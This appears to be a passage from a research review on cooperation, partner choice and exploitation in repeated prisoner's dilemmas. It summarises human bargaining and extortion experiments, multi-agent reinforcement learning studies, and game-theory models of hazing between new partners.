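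In standard theory, an extra pound on a player's own fallback raises that player's share by 50p, and an extra pound on the other player's fallback lowers it by 50p. The sizes of the two effects therefore add up to 1 if people use their position fully. When neither fallback was more than £5, the total was only 0.27 for pairs who made simultaneous demands and 0.67 for pairs who could exchange offers. When one fallback was more than £5, the totals rose to 0.70 and 0.82, and 0.82 is statistically indistinguishable from 1.

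The attraction of an equal split probably explains much of this. When neither fallback was above £5, 54% of agreements in simultaneous bargaining and 42% in open bargaining were equal splits. When one fallback was above £5, an equal split would have given that player less than the fallback, and these shares fell to 5% and 8%. An exit matters most when it is better than the deal on offer, as the outside-option principle implies, but a worse exit still moved the split. The principle may not strictly apply here, since players received their fallback whenever the negotiation failed, whether or not they had chosen to walk away.

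An exit can also help the weaker side, even if it is worth nothing. In *Gaming with Fairness*, Zwick and Mak describe an experiment by Weg and Zwick (1994) in which pairs made alternating offers on how to divide $20. Each rejected offer cost one player $2.00 and the other only $0.10, so in theory the player with the lower cost should get almost everything. Some pairs could also quit, which left both players with only the costs they had already run up. Quitting never pays, so in theory the option should not matter.

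The right to quit greatly reduced what low-cost players demanded and received. By the third game, the top quarter of low-cost players who made the first offer demanded at least $18 when nobody could quit, but at least $14 when quitting was possible. Low-cost players got at least 80% of the money in 59% of these games without the right to quit, and in none with it. High-cost players quit in only 4 of 108 games. Zwick and Mak suggest that quitting lets the weaker player end the inequality, whereas continuing to reject offers only increases it. A program that learns from rewards alone might not respond in the same way, because it would rarely experience a partner quitting.

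These negotiations were about dividing a fixed sum, and the players did not have to keep cooperating afterwards. In a repeated dilemma, the weaker side can retaliate every round, and the stronger side has to keep its partner cooperating while taking more than an equal share.

### When only one side may replace the other

Hilbe, Hagel and Milinski (2016), in *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, tested this view with 167 biology students in Germany. In each group, one "double player" played a separate prisoner's dilemma with each of two "single players" for 60 rounds. The payoffs were 5, 3, 1 and 0 points, and each point was worth ten cents. In 17 groups, the same three people played throughout. The other 29 groups had a third single player, so one single player always sat out and earned nothing. After every ten rounds, the double player could swap one of the active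 single players for the one sitting out. Everyone in a group could see all the moves.

Single players could never leave. They could retaliate by defecting, but the rules forbade them to talk, which made it hard to form the kind of coalition Emerson described. The threat of replacement also lowered the payoff they could be sure of. A single player in a permanent group could always get 1 point a round by defecting, but one whom the double player replaced got 0. As in the top row of the table above, a double player could in theory defect in almost every round while the active single players always cooperated. Equal outcomes were also possible in theory in both kinds of group.

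The right to replace partners raised cooperation, as the sorting view would predict. Single players cooperated in 55.2% of rounds, compared with 42.4% in permanent groups, and double players cooperated in 45.3%, compared with 38.6%. When a single player had cooperated in half of the rounds or fewer, double players replaced them 51% of the time, compared with 17% for more cooperative single players. Double players also tended to replace whichever of their two partners had cooperated less.

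The benefits went to the double players. Their earnings rose from 20.7 to 24.3 cents per game in each round, while the single players earned about the same, 18.8 cents in permanent groups and 19.4 in the others, even though they cooperated more. These averages leave out the rounds in which a single player sat out. Counting those rounds as zeros lowers the average to about 12.9 cents per single player per round, although some of this loss is due to the design, which had three people competing for two places.

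Hilbe and colleagues then looked for extortioners. They counted a double player as an extortioner if it cooperated at least 10% less than its partners and the more cooperative partner earned more than the less cooperative one. Only 1 of the 17 double players in permanent groups met both conditions, compared with 13 of the 29 who could replace their partners. In the groups with extortioners, the double players cooperated 37% of the time and the single players 59%.

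| Groups in which the double player could replace partners | Double player, cents per game | Active single players, cents per game |
|---|---|---|
| 13 groups with an extortioner | 27.1 | 16.1 |
| 16 other groups | 22.1 | 22.1 |

Players who resisted an extortioner earned less. In groups with an extortioner, the least cooperative single player was active for only 30 of the 60 rounds on average and earned €4.59 in total, compared with 35.3 rounds and €7.53 in groups without one. In questionnaires afterwards, many of those who had resisted seemed to regret it. Extortioners cooperated less in the second half of each ten-round block, just before they decided whom to replace, perhaps because their partners then had the most to lose by retaliating.

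The link between the right to replace partners and exploitation is fairly strong evidence for the power view, but how much extortioners gain is less certain. Hilbe and colleagues identified extortioners by their behavior, so their 5-cent advantage over other double players may partly reflect having more submissive partners. The treatment also combined the right to replace a partner with a substitute who was ready to play and a loss of all income for the person replaced. An experiment that paid replaced players 10 cents a round, as much as they could get from mutual defection, would show how much of the effect comes from the loss of all income.

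The double players also used much less power than they had. Even the extortioners earned only 27.1 cents per game, less than the 30 they would have earned from steady mutual cooperation, and no double player averaged more than 34.3. Most did not exploit their partners at all, by the researchers' definition. Some may have cared about fairness, and others may not have seen the opportunity. The reinforcement learners described earlier give no weight to a partner's earnings, so fairness would not restrain them, but they would still have to learn by trial and error how much a partner will tolerate.

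### Where the two views part

The two views agree when both partners can leave for somebody equally good, because each partner then has a fallback of 3 and neither can profit from defecting on the other. The views make different predictions when only one partner can leave or refuse. The sorting view predicts that one partner's freedom to leave is enough to put pressure on defectors, while the power view predicts that it puts pressure only on the partner who cannot leave, and that the other is free to defect. The cooperation rate may rise in both cases, so we cannot use it to tell which view is right.

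Sorting can work even when the mover knows nothing about its next partner, as it did in the simulations by Graser and colleagues. Power depends more on this knowledge, because the value of leaving depends on the partner the mover expects to find. Suppose that half of A's potential partners always cooperate, the other half always defect, and A must keep whichever one it draws. A would get 3 points a round from a cooperator and 1 from a defector, so leaving is worth 2 on average. B could then defect in up to a third of the rounds without giving A a reason to leave. If A knew which candidates were cooperators, leaving would be worth 3, and any defection by B would give A a reason to leave.

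The views differ most when partners are of unequal value, a case the sorting models leave out. Suppose A can move to a partner worth 4 points a round, while B's fallback is still 1. B can keep A only by letting it defect in half the rounds, which gives A 4 points and B 1.5. B is better off accepting this than losing A. If the new partner is worth 4.5, B would have to accept defection in three quarters of the rounds and would get only 0.75, less than its fallback, so B lets A go. A can therefore stay and exploit B when its alternative is modestly better, but it leaves when the alternative is much better.

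## Reinforcement learners that can drop or pick partners

The sorting view and the power view both describe agents that already know what their options are worth. A reinforcement learner has to discover this during training, while the other agents are also changing. Several experiments have trained such learners in populations where every agent had the same payoffs and the same right to choose partners. The two views do not differ in that case, so the experiments mainly test whether agents that pursue only their own reward can learn to sort themselves, and how they treat each other while they are learning.

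### Picking partners by their last move

In the experiment by Anastassacos and colleagues, each agent used Q-learning to train two parts, one that selected a partner and another that chose whether to cooperate. Selecting a partner earned no points, so the selecting part had to learn from the points the agent got in the game that followed. Defecting on a cooperator earned 4 points, mutual cooperation 3, mutual defection 1 and cooperating with a defector 0. Agents made a random move 5% of the time and picked a random partner 10% of the time. Because they knew only an opponent's last move, they could learn just four ways to play: always cooperate, always defect, Tit-for-Tat, or reverse Tit-for-Tat, which defects on cooperators and cooperates with defectors.

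Across 14 runs, training went through four phases. For roughly the first 2,500 episodes, agents learned to defect. They had not yet learned to pick partners well, so an agent could not attract better partners by cooperating.

In the second phase, agents picked cooperators but mostly defected on them, so exploitation replaced much of the mutual defection. Cooperators received far more invitations than other agents but earned about the same. We would expect this on the power view when agents can pick partners who cannot refuse. But the extra games also gave cooperators more chances to meet each other, and random moves gave all agents some experience of mutual cooperation.

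Exploitation declined from about episode 5,000, when agents began to retaliate. Defectors looking for a victim could see only that a candidate had cooperated last time, so they could not tell unconditional cooperators from the many Tit-for-Tat players who had also cooperated. As Tit-for-Tat spread, defectors increasingly scored 1 point instead of 4. Mutual cooperation overtook exploitation around episode 10,000, by which time about 90% of chosen partners had cooperated in their last game. After about 15,000 episodes, a large majority of games ended in mutual cooperation, and Tit-for-Tat was the most common strategy.

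The third phase was also the most unequal. Agents that always cooperated earned the most, and agents that always defected earned the least on average, although in one run a defector was still among the two most successful agents at episode 7,500. Unconditional cooperators benefited when Tit-for-Tat players retaliated against defectors, but only the Tit-for-Tat players were picked less often as a result.

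Randomly paired agents learned only to defect, so cooperation depended on partner choice. But partner choice helped defectors first, and cooperation took over only once enough agents retaliated. When agents tried random actions more often, the population went through these phases faster but cooperated less in the end. When they explored too little, the population did not reach cooperation even in twice as many episodes.

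Reinforcement learners seem to learn to pick cooperators easily. In *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* (Dasgupta and Musolesi, 2023), they ended up selecting cooperators in nearly all interactions, whatever forms of punishment were available.

Better information about candidates does not always help cooperators, because defectors can use it too. Son, Hailes and Musolesi (2026), in *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation*, trained 32 agents on a similar task and varied how many of a candidate's past moves they could see. Mutual cooperation ended at about the same level whether agents saw one, five or ten moves, but it peaked after about 50,000 rounds with one move and about 100,000 with five or ten. A longer record helps defectors find partners who will not retaliate, because an unconditional cooperator's record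 contains almost no defections, while a Tit-for-Tat player's contains some.

Identifying opponents reduced cooperation more. When agents were given their opponent's identity and last move, mutual cooperation fell below 30%. Son and colleagues attribute this to popular cooperators having more to learn than defectors. Other agents rarely pick a defector, so it only has to learn how to treat the partner it picks itself. A popular cooperator has to learn separately to retaliate against each agent that exploits it. When agents could see five or ten past moves, they relied less on identity, and mutual cooperation rose above 50%.

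Defectors also do well if news of their behavior does not spread. Leung, Turrini and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Cooperate with Minimal Observability*, used the same payoffs as Anastassacos and colleagues but let each of 30 agents remember only how others had last treated it. Exploitation became the most common outcome. When one randomly chosen agent observed each game, over 90% of interactions eventually ended in mutual cooperation.

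### Leaving for a random partner

Leung and Turrini (2024), in *Learning Partner Selection Rules that Sustain Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, removed most of the agents' freedom to choose partners. Their 20 Q-learners could leave a partner but could not compare or pick replacements. An episode had 20 rounds with the 5-3-1-0 payoffs. Before each round, every agent saw its partner's last move and decided whether to stay. If either member of a pair left, both went into a pool that paired its members at random, sometimes with the partner they had just left. Each agent then saw its current partner's last move and chose whether to cooperate. An agent therefore had some information about a new partner, but only after leaving the old one. Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026), in *Defection at First Sight*, removed that information.

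Unlike the agents of Anastassacos and colleagues, these agents used Boltzmann exploration. They almost always chose the action with the higher estimated reward when the gap between the two estimates was large, but only slightly more often than the other action when the gap was small.

During the first 500 episodes, agents learned to defect and changed partners most of the time. By episode 3,000, many had learned either to stay with any partner or to follow Out-for-Tat, but defection was still dominant. Between episodes 3,000 and 20,000, Out-for-Tat became the most common rule for leaving, and agents began to learn Tit-for-Tat and unconditional cooperation. Nearly 80% of agents cooperated by episode 100,000 and about 85% by episode 200,000. Runs with 40 or 60 agents gave practically the same results. In the control with random matching, the population soon learned to defect.

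Agents probably learned Out-for-Tat before cooperation because the rule helps them whether they cooperate or defect. A cooperator gets 3 points from another cooperator and 0 from a defector, so having a cooperative partner is worth 3 extra points a round. A defector gets 5 from a cooperator and 1 from another defector, a difference of 4. Most agents that followed Out-for-Tat in the early episodes were still defecting, so they were trying to find and keep cooperators to exploit rather than sorting, which requires the mover to cooperate.

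Defectors helped to spread Out-for-Tat, but it later made defection less attractive, because a defector could exploit an agent only once if that agent followed the rule. Leung and Turrini also ran a version in which every agent had to follow it. Mutual defection fell faster and stabilized earlier, and again more than 80% of agents ended up cooperating. Having to discover the rule delayed cooperation but hardly reduced its final level.

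### Who uses the exit

As cooperation spread, agents left their partners less often. The share of agents changing partners fell to about 45% early in training and then gradually to about 20%. Leung and Turrini examined individual agents in one simulation and found that, late in training, those that always defected made most of the decisions to leave. Only 2 of the 20 agents still always defected at episode 100,000.

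The sorting view would predict this for cooperators. Two cooperators who have found each other earn 60 points in an episode, the most any pair can sustain together, and neither has a reason to leave. A defector's partners either leave or retaliate, so a defector keeps looking for new partners.

But leaving often may not help defectors much. Suppose two defectors each have a cooperative partner, both pairs break up, and everybody else stays. The pool then contains four agents, and random pairing puts the two defectors together one time in three. When that happens, the two cooperators are also paired and will probably stay together. Whenever the defectors leave each other, they are alone in the pool and get paired again. Many of the late departures may have been defectors leaving each other in this way.

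How often an agent leaves is therefore a poor measure of its power. The double players in the experiment by Hilbe and colleagues gained from the right to replace partners because a substitute who could not leave was always available. Here, the defectors' potential victims could also leave, and most had settled with someone else.

The random-matching control does not quite isolate the effect of exit. Agents in the control get a new partner every round whether they want one or not, so the comparison shows the effect of being able to stay. Testing the effect of being able to leave requires a control whose agents must keep the same partner. Anastassacos and colleagues trained such a fixed pair, which learned to defect, but Leung and Turrini report no such control. Since Tit-for-Tat can also work between fixed partners, some of the cooperation Leung and Turrini observed might have emerged without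 exit.

### Cutting links in a network

Leung, Lenaerts and Turrini (2024), in *To Promote Full Cooperation in Social Dilemmas, Agents Need to Unlearn Loyalty*, came closer to this comparison because their baseline was a network in which nobody could change partners. They simulated 1,000 agents with about 30 neighbors each. An agent either cooperated with all its neighbors or defected on all of them. In the hardest version of the dilemma, an agent scored 2 for defecting on a cooperator, 1 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection and −1 for cooperating with a defector.

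At each step, the simulation updated either a link or a strategy. In a link update, two neighbors saw each other's strategy, and each used Q-learning to decide whether to cut the link. If either cut it, one of the two, chosen at random, got a new link to a random agent. The other got no replacement and no points from that update. Leung and Turrini's agents immediately got a new partner if theirs left, but here either agent, including the one that cut the link, could end up with one fewer neighbor.

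The agents decided whether to cooperate by imitating neighbors, not by reinforcement learning. In a strategy update, an agent compared its total payoff with that of a random neighbor and was more likely to copy the neighbor if it had earned more.

In the fixed network, defection won in the prisoner's dilemma. As link updates became more frequent relative to strategy updates, cooperation spread to harder dilemmas, and with fast enough rewiring everyone cooperated even in the hardest one. Defectors earn more at the beginning, when they still have many cooperative neighbors, so agents that are too quick to copy successful neighbors end up copying defection. Cooperators catch up only after they have cut their links with defectors, which takes longer if they have more neighbors.

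Rewiring speed mattered more than the rule the agents learned. In the simulations that Leung and colleagues followed over time, more than 90% of agents learned Out-for-Tat in the first 200,000 of the million steps, whether cooperation or defection eventually won. Where cooperation won, nearly all of them kept the rule. Where defection won, some switched to staying with every neighbor. The researchers call this loyalty and consider it the main obstacle to full cooperation. They have some evidence that it hinders cooperation. When they forced every agent to follow Out-for-Tat, cooperation emerged at lower rewiring speeds than when agents had to learn the rule, and the gap was larger when agents had more neighbors.

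But loyalty also seems to result from defection. Leung and colleagues suggest that agents stay because a random new neighbor might be worse. With the payoffs of the hardest dilemma, this cannot be why a defector stays with another defector, because it gets 0 by staying and cannot get less by leaving. If it cuts the link, it has an even chance of getting a new one, which earns it 2 if the new neighbor cooperates and 0 otherwise. When half of the population cooperates, leaving therefore earns half a point on average. When nobody does, it earns nothing, so the agent stops learning that leaving is better. A defector loses little through this kind of loyalty, which would probably fade if there were more cooperators to move to.

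Very fast rewiring caused a different problem when everyone had to follow Out-for-Tat. Cooperators cut off defectors so thoroughly that some defectors ended up in isolated pairs. The simulation did not let an agent cut its last link, and an agent with one neighbor can only copy that neighbor, so these captive partners went on defecting.

Fan, Leung and Turrini (2025), in *Co-Learning of Strategy and Structure Achieves Full Cooperation in Complex Networks*, replaced imitation with reinforcement learning, so agents learned both how to play and which links to keep. All 100 agents started out linked to one another. Either side could cut a link, except an agent's last one, but a new link needed the consent of both. Averaged over 200 simulations, the population reached full cooperation after about 10,000 episodes, whereas under random matching mutual defection soon took over. Most agents again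 learned Out-for-Tat before Tit-for-Tat.

Requiring consent did little to keep defectors out, because most agents learned to accept links with any stranger. An agent deciding on a new link knew only its own last move, not the stranger's, so it could not tell which strangers to refuse. It could protect itself only afterwards, by cutting the link.

### How quickly partners can change

Pacheco, Traulsen and Nowak (2006), in *Co-evolution of strategy and structure in complex networks with dynamical linking*, had already explained why speed matters. If links change much faster than strategies, the effect is the same as changing the payoffs. Suppose links between two cooperators last twice as long as links involving a defector, and each round of a prisoner's dilemma gives 5, 3, 1 or 0. In the time a defector earns 5 from a cooperator before losing the link, two cooperators earn 6 each. Cooperating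 with a cooperator now earns more than defecting on one, while defecting on a defector still earns more than cooperating, so it is best to do what one's partner does. This advantage for cooperators disappears if agents change strategy before they gain from the extra rounds that longer links provide.

Faster may not always be better. *Enabling Imitation-Based Cooperation in Dynamic Social Networks* (Bara, Turrini and Andrighetto, 2022) reports that some research points to a threshold speed above which cooperation emerges, and other research to a "Goldilocks zone" that is neither too slow nor too fast.

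Weng and Lee (2025) found a third pattern in *Q-Learning—Driven Adaptive Rewiring for Cooperative Control in Heterogeneous Networks*, which simulated 50,000 Q-learners that had four neighbors on average and could treat each one differently. When agents could reconsider links every round, cooperation exceeded 90% in most of the milder dilemmas. It dropped sharply when they could do so only every 100 rounds, and partly recovered in mild dilemmas when they had to wait 10,000 rounds. Weng and Lee suggest that frequent changes let cooperators escape defectors, while very rare changes give them time to build good relationships.

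These results are hard to compare with the others because Weng and Lee let an agent cut a link only if it had cooperated and its neighbor had defected, so a defector could not leave to avoid retaliation. Their results show how quickly victims need to be able to escape, but offer little evidence about the effect of speed when defectors can leave too.

### Whether ostracism causes cooperation

In each of these populations, learners came to leave defectors and keep cooperators. In the populations that learned both partner choice and cooperation by reinforcement, this happened before most learners cooperated. That order suggests, but does not establish, that ostracism causes cooperation. Ueshima, Omidshafiei and Shirado (2023), in *Deconstructing Cooperation and Ostracism via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether it does with two agents, so neither could leave for another partner.

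Both agents learned by a version of Q-learning that uses neural networks. They trained for 200,000 episodes of 10 rounds each, with payoffs of 2, 1, 0 and −1. They played only if both chose to connect. Otherwise each got 0, the same as from mutual defection. Depending on the condition, the agents could change the connection every round, every second round or never. In some conditions, the researchers also fixed part of one agent's behavior, while the other agent always learned all of its behavior.

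| What the researchers fixed in one agent | Connection never changes | Can change every second round | Can change every round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No lasting cooperation | No lasting cooperation | No lasting cooperation |
| It always cooperates | Cooperation collapses | Cooperation collapses | Cooperation dips, then recovers |
| It plays Tit-for-Tat | Cooperation in most runs | Cooperation in most runs, but slower to develop | Cooperation develops quickly and lasts |
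| It connects to cooperators and cuts off defectors | No lasting cooperation | No lasting cooperation | No lasting cooperation |

The last row is the most direct test. One agent always cut off a partner that had defected, but it was free to learn whether to cooperate itself. It learned to defect. Its partner then lost nothing by being cut off, because it could earn at most 0 from a defector, the same as with no connection.

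An agent that always cooperated gave its partner something to lose by defecting. When it could change the connection every round, it learned to connect 63% of the time after its partner had cooperated and 40% of the time after its partner had defected, which was enough for cooperation to recover. When it could change the connection only every second round, it connected about 30% of the time in either case, and cooperation collapsed. Two ordinary learners chose to connect about 85% of the time whatever the other had done, since two defectors cannot exploit each other.

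Ueshima and colleagues also let agents change the connection at random without learning from the results. Cooperation almost disappeared, even with a Tit-for-Tat player, partly because random choices left the agents connected only a quarter of the time. The researchers concluded that agents learn ostracism from cooperation, and that ostracism then protects existing cooperation.

Leung and Turrini found the opposite order, with Out-for-Tat spreading while most agents still defected. In their population, unlike in the pair, an agent that left a defector might meet a cooperator, so Out-for-Tat benefited even agents that defected, and any two cooperators that met could stay together. When the researchers forced every agent to follow Out-for-Tat, cooperation emerged sooner, which is evidence that ostracism contributes to cooperation in a population.

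But ostracism is not sufficient there either, because defection won in some of Leung and colleagues' networks after more than 90% of agents had learned Out-for-Tat. One reason is the variance condition of Russell and colleagues, that leaving defectors helps only if potential partners differ enough. Ostracism therefore seems to strengthen cooperation when there are already some cooperators to bring together and agents can leave quickly enough.

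### Exit from the start of training

All of these experiments fixed who could leave, and how often, before training began, and none switched an agent's exit option on or off partway through. Ueshima and colleagues compared three levels of mobility, but each pair kept the same level for all 200,000 episodes.

Agents in the studies by Leung and Turrini and by Fan and colleagues mostly learned when to leave before they learned how to cooperate. An agent that learned to cooperate with a permanent partner and then gained an exit would learn the two in the opposite order. It would have reliable estimates of what cooperation brings but no experience of leaving. Whether it ever found out what the exit was worth might depend on how much it still explored. The amount of exploration also affected whether agents in the study by Anastassacos and colleagues reached cooperation at all.

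The agents in each experiment also had the same options as the agents around them. Defecting stopped being rewarding partly because the victims had learned to leave or retaliate. If only one agent became mobile, it would meet partners that had never learned to leave, and it might exploit each of them for longer. Because all cooperators were equally valuable partners, no agent could learn the benefit of dropping a good partner for a better one.

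The always-cooperating agent in the experiment by Ueshima and colleagues comes closest to the missing case, since it already cooperated when it learned how to use its exit option. But the researchers had fixed its cooperation, so it could cut off its partner but could not start to exploit that partner.

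## When the next partner is a stranger

Most of the learners in the last section could see what a new partner had last done, so a defector could not hide its record by changing partners. It can do so if partners know nothing about each other when they meet.

### Defecting and moving on

With the 5-3-1-0 payoffs, an agent that defects on every new partner and leaves after one round earns 5 points from a stranger who cooperates at the first meeting and 1 from a stranger who defects. If a share q of strangers cooperate, the agent averages 5q + (1 − q) = 1 + 4q points a round. Cooperating with a steady partner who also cooperates would earn it 3 points a round, so defecting and moving on is better when q is more than one half. At q = 0.75, the agent averages 4 points a round.

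The agent needs to know only roughly how many strangers cooperate, not anything about a particular stranger. Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara (2009), in *Voluntarily Separable Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, call this strategy "hit-and-run". As in the model by Graser and colleagues, the strategy rules out a stable population in which everyone cooperates at the first meeting.

The value of leaving a partner depends on the share of cooperators among the strangers looking for a partner. That share may be far lower than in the whole population, because defectors lose their partners more often.

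Berker and Conitzer (2024), in *Computing Optimal Equilibria in Repeated Games with Restarts*, use the term "serial defectors" for players who cheat one partner and then move on to another. They point out that AI agents, such as trading bots, might find it easier than people to hide who they are. They also explain that a victim's strongest punishment is to leave, because a cheater facing anything worse would leave and start over with somebody new. Deterrence therefore depends on what a cheater faces when it starts over.

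### How long a hazing period has to be

A hazing period makes starting over unpleasant. Suppose both members of every new pair defect for k rounds, then cooperate for as long as the pair lasts. A player leaves if its partner deviates. Let d be the weight a player gives to a point in the next round relative to a point now, so a point two rounds ahead has weight d². In the model by Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara, d is the chance that both partners survive to play another round. If each survives with probability 0.95, d is about 0.9.

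A player who cheats once cooperation has begun gets 5 instead of 3, a gain of 2. It then goes through k rounds of mutual defection with somebody new and gets 1 instead of 3 in each of them, so it loses 2d + 2d² + … + 2dᵏ. After that it is in a cooperative pair again. Cheating therefore does not pay when

d + d² + … + dᵏ ≥ 1.

Nobody gains by breaking the plan during the hazing period either, because defecting is already the best reply to a partner who defects, and a player who leaves early has to start again from the first round.

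| Arrangement | Smallest d that deters cheating | How long a pair then lasts on average | Average points per round when d = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One round of hazing | None below 1 | – | Not stable |
| Two rounds | 0.618 | 2.6 rounds | 2.62 |
| Three rounds | 0.544 | 2.2 rounds | 2.46 |
| Four rounds | 0.519 | 2.1 rounds | 2.31 |
| Permanent pair, no hazing | 0.5 | 2 rounds | 3 |

One round of hazing never suffices, because the cheater gains 2 points now and loses 2 points later. The last row describes partners who cannot leave and who respond to a single defection by defecting forever, which game theorists call grim punishment. A cheater then loses 2 points in every later round, which deters cheating if d is at least one half. Longer hazing lowers the required d towards one half, but it always stays above that, so cooperation requires more patience when players can leave than when they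 cannot. Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026), in *Convergence of Replicator Dynamics in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with Restarts*, derived the same two figures for these payoffs, 0.618 for two rounds and 0.5 as the hazing period grows without limit.

### Who pays for hazing

Hazing also hurts honest players, and some of them lose more than the cheater does. With two rounds of hazing, and ignoring d, a cheater gains 2 points and then loses 4. Its victim gets 0 instead of 3, then also loses 4 with its next partner. A player whose partner leaves for no reason loses 4 too.

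Players can lose fewer points before reaching full cooperation if the game allows partial cooperation. In an example by Berker and Conitzer, each player gets 4 points for mutual defection, 5 for partial cooperation and 8 for full cooperation, while a player who defects on a full cooperator gets 14. Compared with full cooperation, a player loses 4 + 3 = 7 points in one round of defection followed by one of partial cooperation, which is more than the 6 that a cheater gains. Two rounds of defection would lose the player 8.

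Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara found that players can spend less time hazing, or defecting on new partners before cooperating, if they don't all haze for the same number of rounds. With the 5-3-1-0 payoffs and d = 0.95, their formulas imply that a population can be stable if about nine in ten of the players looking for a partner haze for one round and the rest for two. When the two types meet, the one-round player cooperates in the second round while the other still defects, so it gets 0 and leaves. The risk of such a meeting makes a good partner worth keeping, so most players can start to cooperate a round earlier. Everyone averages 2.88 points a round, compared with 2.81 if all players hazed for two rounds. Russell and colleagues' variance condition for policy-gradient learners rests on a similar idea, that losing a partner matters only if the next one might be worse.

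A little information can also replace some of the hazing. *Voluntarily Separable Prisoner's Dilemma with Reference Letters* lets players give a letter to a partner once the two have begun to cooperate. Nobody can verify a letter's contents, but its existence is enough to shorten the hazing period, presumably because a player who cheats at the first opportunity leaves without one.

The two partners need not give up the same amount. Fleischmann, Fragkia and Berker (2025), in *Beyond Symmetry in Repeated Games with Restarts*, describe a game in which the way to deter cheating that loses the least payoff is a single round where one player gets 5 and the other 50, before both get 99 a round. One player therefore gives up 94 points and the other 49, even though the game is symmetric. In the main version of their model, players keep the same role with every new partner, so the same players always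 give up more. The model does not explain how the roles come about. A player with better alternatives might be able to insist on the role that gives up less.

Fleischmann and colleagues also let players leave when their partner has done nothing wrong, which can undermine turn-taking. Suppose A earns 1 and B earns 0 in the first round, and the reverse happens in the second. A does best by leaving after every first round, so B never gets its turn.

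Hazing may also last longer than it needs to. Russell and colleagues simulated populations that copy successful plans, where each plan is a fixed sequence of moves. With seven-move plans and the 5-3-1-0 payoffs, 17 plans are stable, including permanent defection. Populations that started from random mixtures were most likely to settle on plans with more defection than necessary. Only one plan is best for everyone, and each of the other stable plans exploits it by defecting at some point. Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara suggest that newcomers could escape longer hazing by using a new greeting to recognize one another and then hazing for fewer rounds.

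Accidental break-ups make cooperation harder to sustain. If pairs break up by accident with probability e after each round, the weight on the next round falls from d to d(1 − e). With these payoffs, no plan that ends in cooperation is stable when e is one half or more, however patient the players are. But the model leaves out the search for a new partner, because partners who disagree start over with each other.

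### Learners with no information about new partners

In *Defection at First Sight*, Russell and colleagues tested whether learners would discover hazing by themselves. They kept Leung and Turrini's payoffs and design, in which 20 Q-learners play episodes of 20 rounds and can leave for a random partner, but gave agents no information about new partners. Each agent learned one rule for its first round with a partner and another for all later rounds. The rules could not depend on how many rounds of the episode remained, so agents could not learn to defect just before the end.

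The agents learned to defect at a first meeting within 100 episodes, but they took much longer to learn what to do next. Between episodes 10,000 and 100,000, Out-for-Tat became the most common rule for leaving in later rounds. By about episode 1 million, unconditional cooperation and Tit-for-Tat had replaced defection in those rounds. Most agents ended up defecting once, staying, and then cooperating or reciprocating.

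Mutual cooperation rose to about 75% of games after 5 million episodes and stayed there. Under random matching, the agents soon learned to defect. Leung and Turrini's agents had reached about 85% within 200,000 episodes, so learners without information about new partners still learned to cooperate, but less often and far more slowly.

By the arithmetic above, a single round of hazing should not have been enough, and Russell and colleagues note that no cooperative plan that short is stable if cheating only restarts the plan. In a population, though, an agent that changes partners loses more than it would by repeating the opening round, because cooperators who find each other stay together and the pool is left with many defectors. A cheater gains 2 points and loses 2 in the opening round with its next partner, so it breaks even if that partner then cooperates. But suppose that one in five potential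 partners defects again in the second round. An agent that cooperates with such a partner earns 1 point in two rounds instead of 6, and has to look again. This risk lowers the cheater's total by 1.25 points on average, so cheating leaves it worse off.

Hazing only slightly reduces the earnings of a pair that stays together, from 60 points each over an episode to 58. But an agent loses another 2 points each time it changes partners, and late in training about 25% of agents were still changing partners. First meetings, at which nearly everyone defects, probably explain most of the missing cooperation.

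A newcomer that cooperates immediately does worst, usually getting 0. Some agents learned to defect on such newcomers and then leave them, but to stay with partners who had also defected. Russell and colleagues suggest that this hit-and-run rule avoids retaliation and leaves a chance of finding another victim. It is hard to know how much the agents relied on it, because once almost everyone defected at a first meeting, an agent with this rule behaved nearly the same as one that always stayed. So agents had little experience from which to learn the difference.

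When agents could learn separate rules for the first, second and later rounds, most defected twice before cooperating. This is closer to the two rounds the theory requires, but mutual cooperation reached only about 60% after 10 million episodes. The researchers think agents found it harder to tell which behavior would bring lasting rewards because they had more possible strategies and their partners often left. The extra round of hazing also lowers cooperation directly.

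### Choosing partners who cannot refuse

In that experiment, either partner could leave after a round. In *Learning to Cooperate with Minimal Observability*, Leung and colleagues gave the choosing agent more freedom and the chosen agent less. Each of 30 agents picked a partner every round, and the partner could not refuse. The choosing agent knew only how the other agents had last treated it. Defecting on a cooperator earned 4 points instead of 5.

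After about 5,000 episodes, the most common outcome was that one agent defected and the other cooperated. Learners like these end up in mutual defection under random pairing, so partner choice had replaced much of the mutual defection with one-sided exploitation. The two agents together earn 4 points instead of 2, but the cooperator gets 0 instead of 1.

By the end, most agents always defected, and the few that always cooperated were popular targets. At the peak, an average of 18 different agents picked each unconditional cooperator in a single episode, and about 9 did so later. Agents chose only 1.5 different partners per episode on average. Many defectors had apparently found a cooperator to exploit and kept choosing it.

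This is the closest any of these learning experiments comes to partner choice used as power. The defectors profited because their victims could not refuse another game. The victims could defect in return, but an agent that relied only on its own experience could retaliate only against agents that had already defected on it.

Leung and colleagues then had one randomly chosen agent watch each game and remember both players' moves. This gave each agent an average of two extra observations per round. Exploitation and mutual cooperation were about equally common until episode 12,500, but after episode 17,000 more than 90% of games ended in mutual cooperation. An agent that had watched a defector could retaliate without being its victim, so defecting on one partner lowered the defector's possible rewards from others. Observers also saw Tit-for-Tat players cooperate and picked them more often.

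The right to refuse did not contribute to this improvement, since chosen agents still had to play. But the observers may not account for all of it. The researchers also let both agents in each game, not just the one that chose, learn whom to pick in future, and that change alone raised mutual cooperation from below 20% to above 40%. Even without observers, about 85% of games ended in mutual cooperation when agents could see, 30% of the time, what others had last done.

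An agent's own experience is less useful in a large population, where it has met a smaller share of the others. With 50 agents, mutual cooperation reached only about 85% with one observer per game, and a second observer raised it above 90% again. Son and colleagues found a related effect without partner choice when 32 learners played against randomly chosen neighbors in a network. In randomly wired networks where agents were fewer than 2.5 steps apart on average, nearly every run ended with more than 80% mutual defection. In networks built around a few hubs, mutual defection stayed below 60% when the average distance was more than 3 steps. One possible reason is that agents in sparse networks keep meeting the same few opponents, so defectors face the consequences of their behavior more often.

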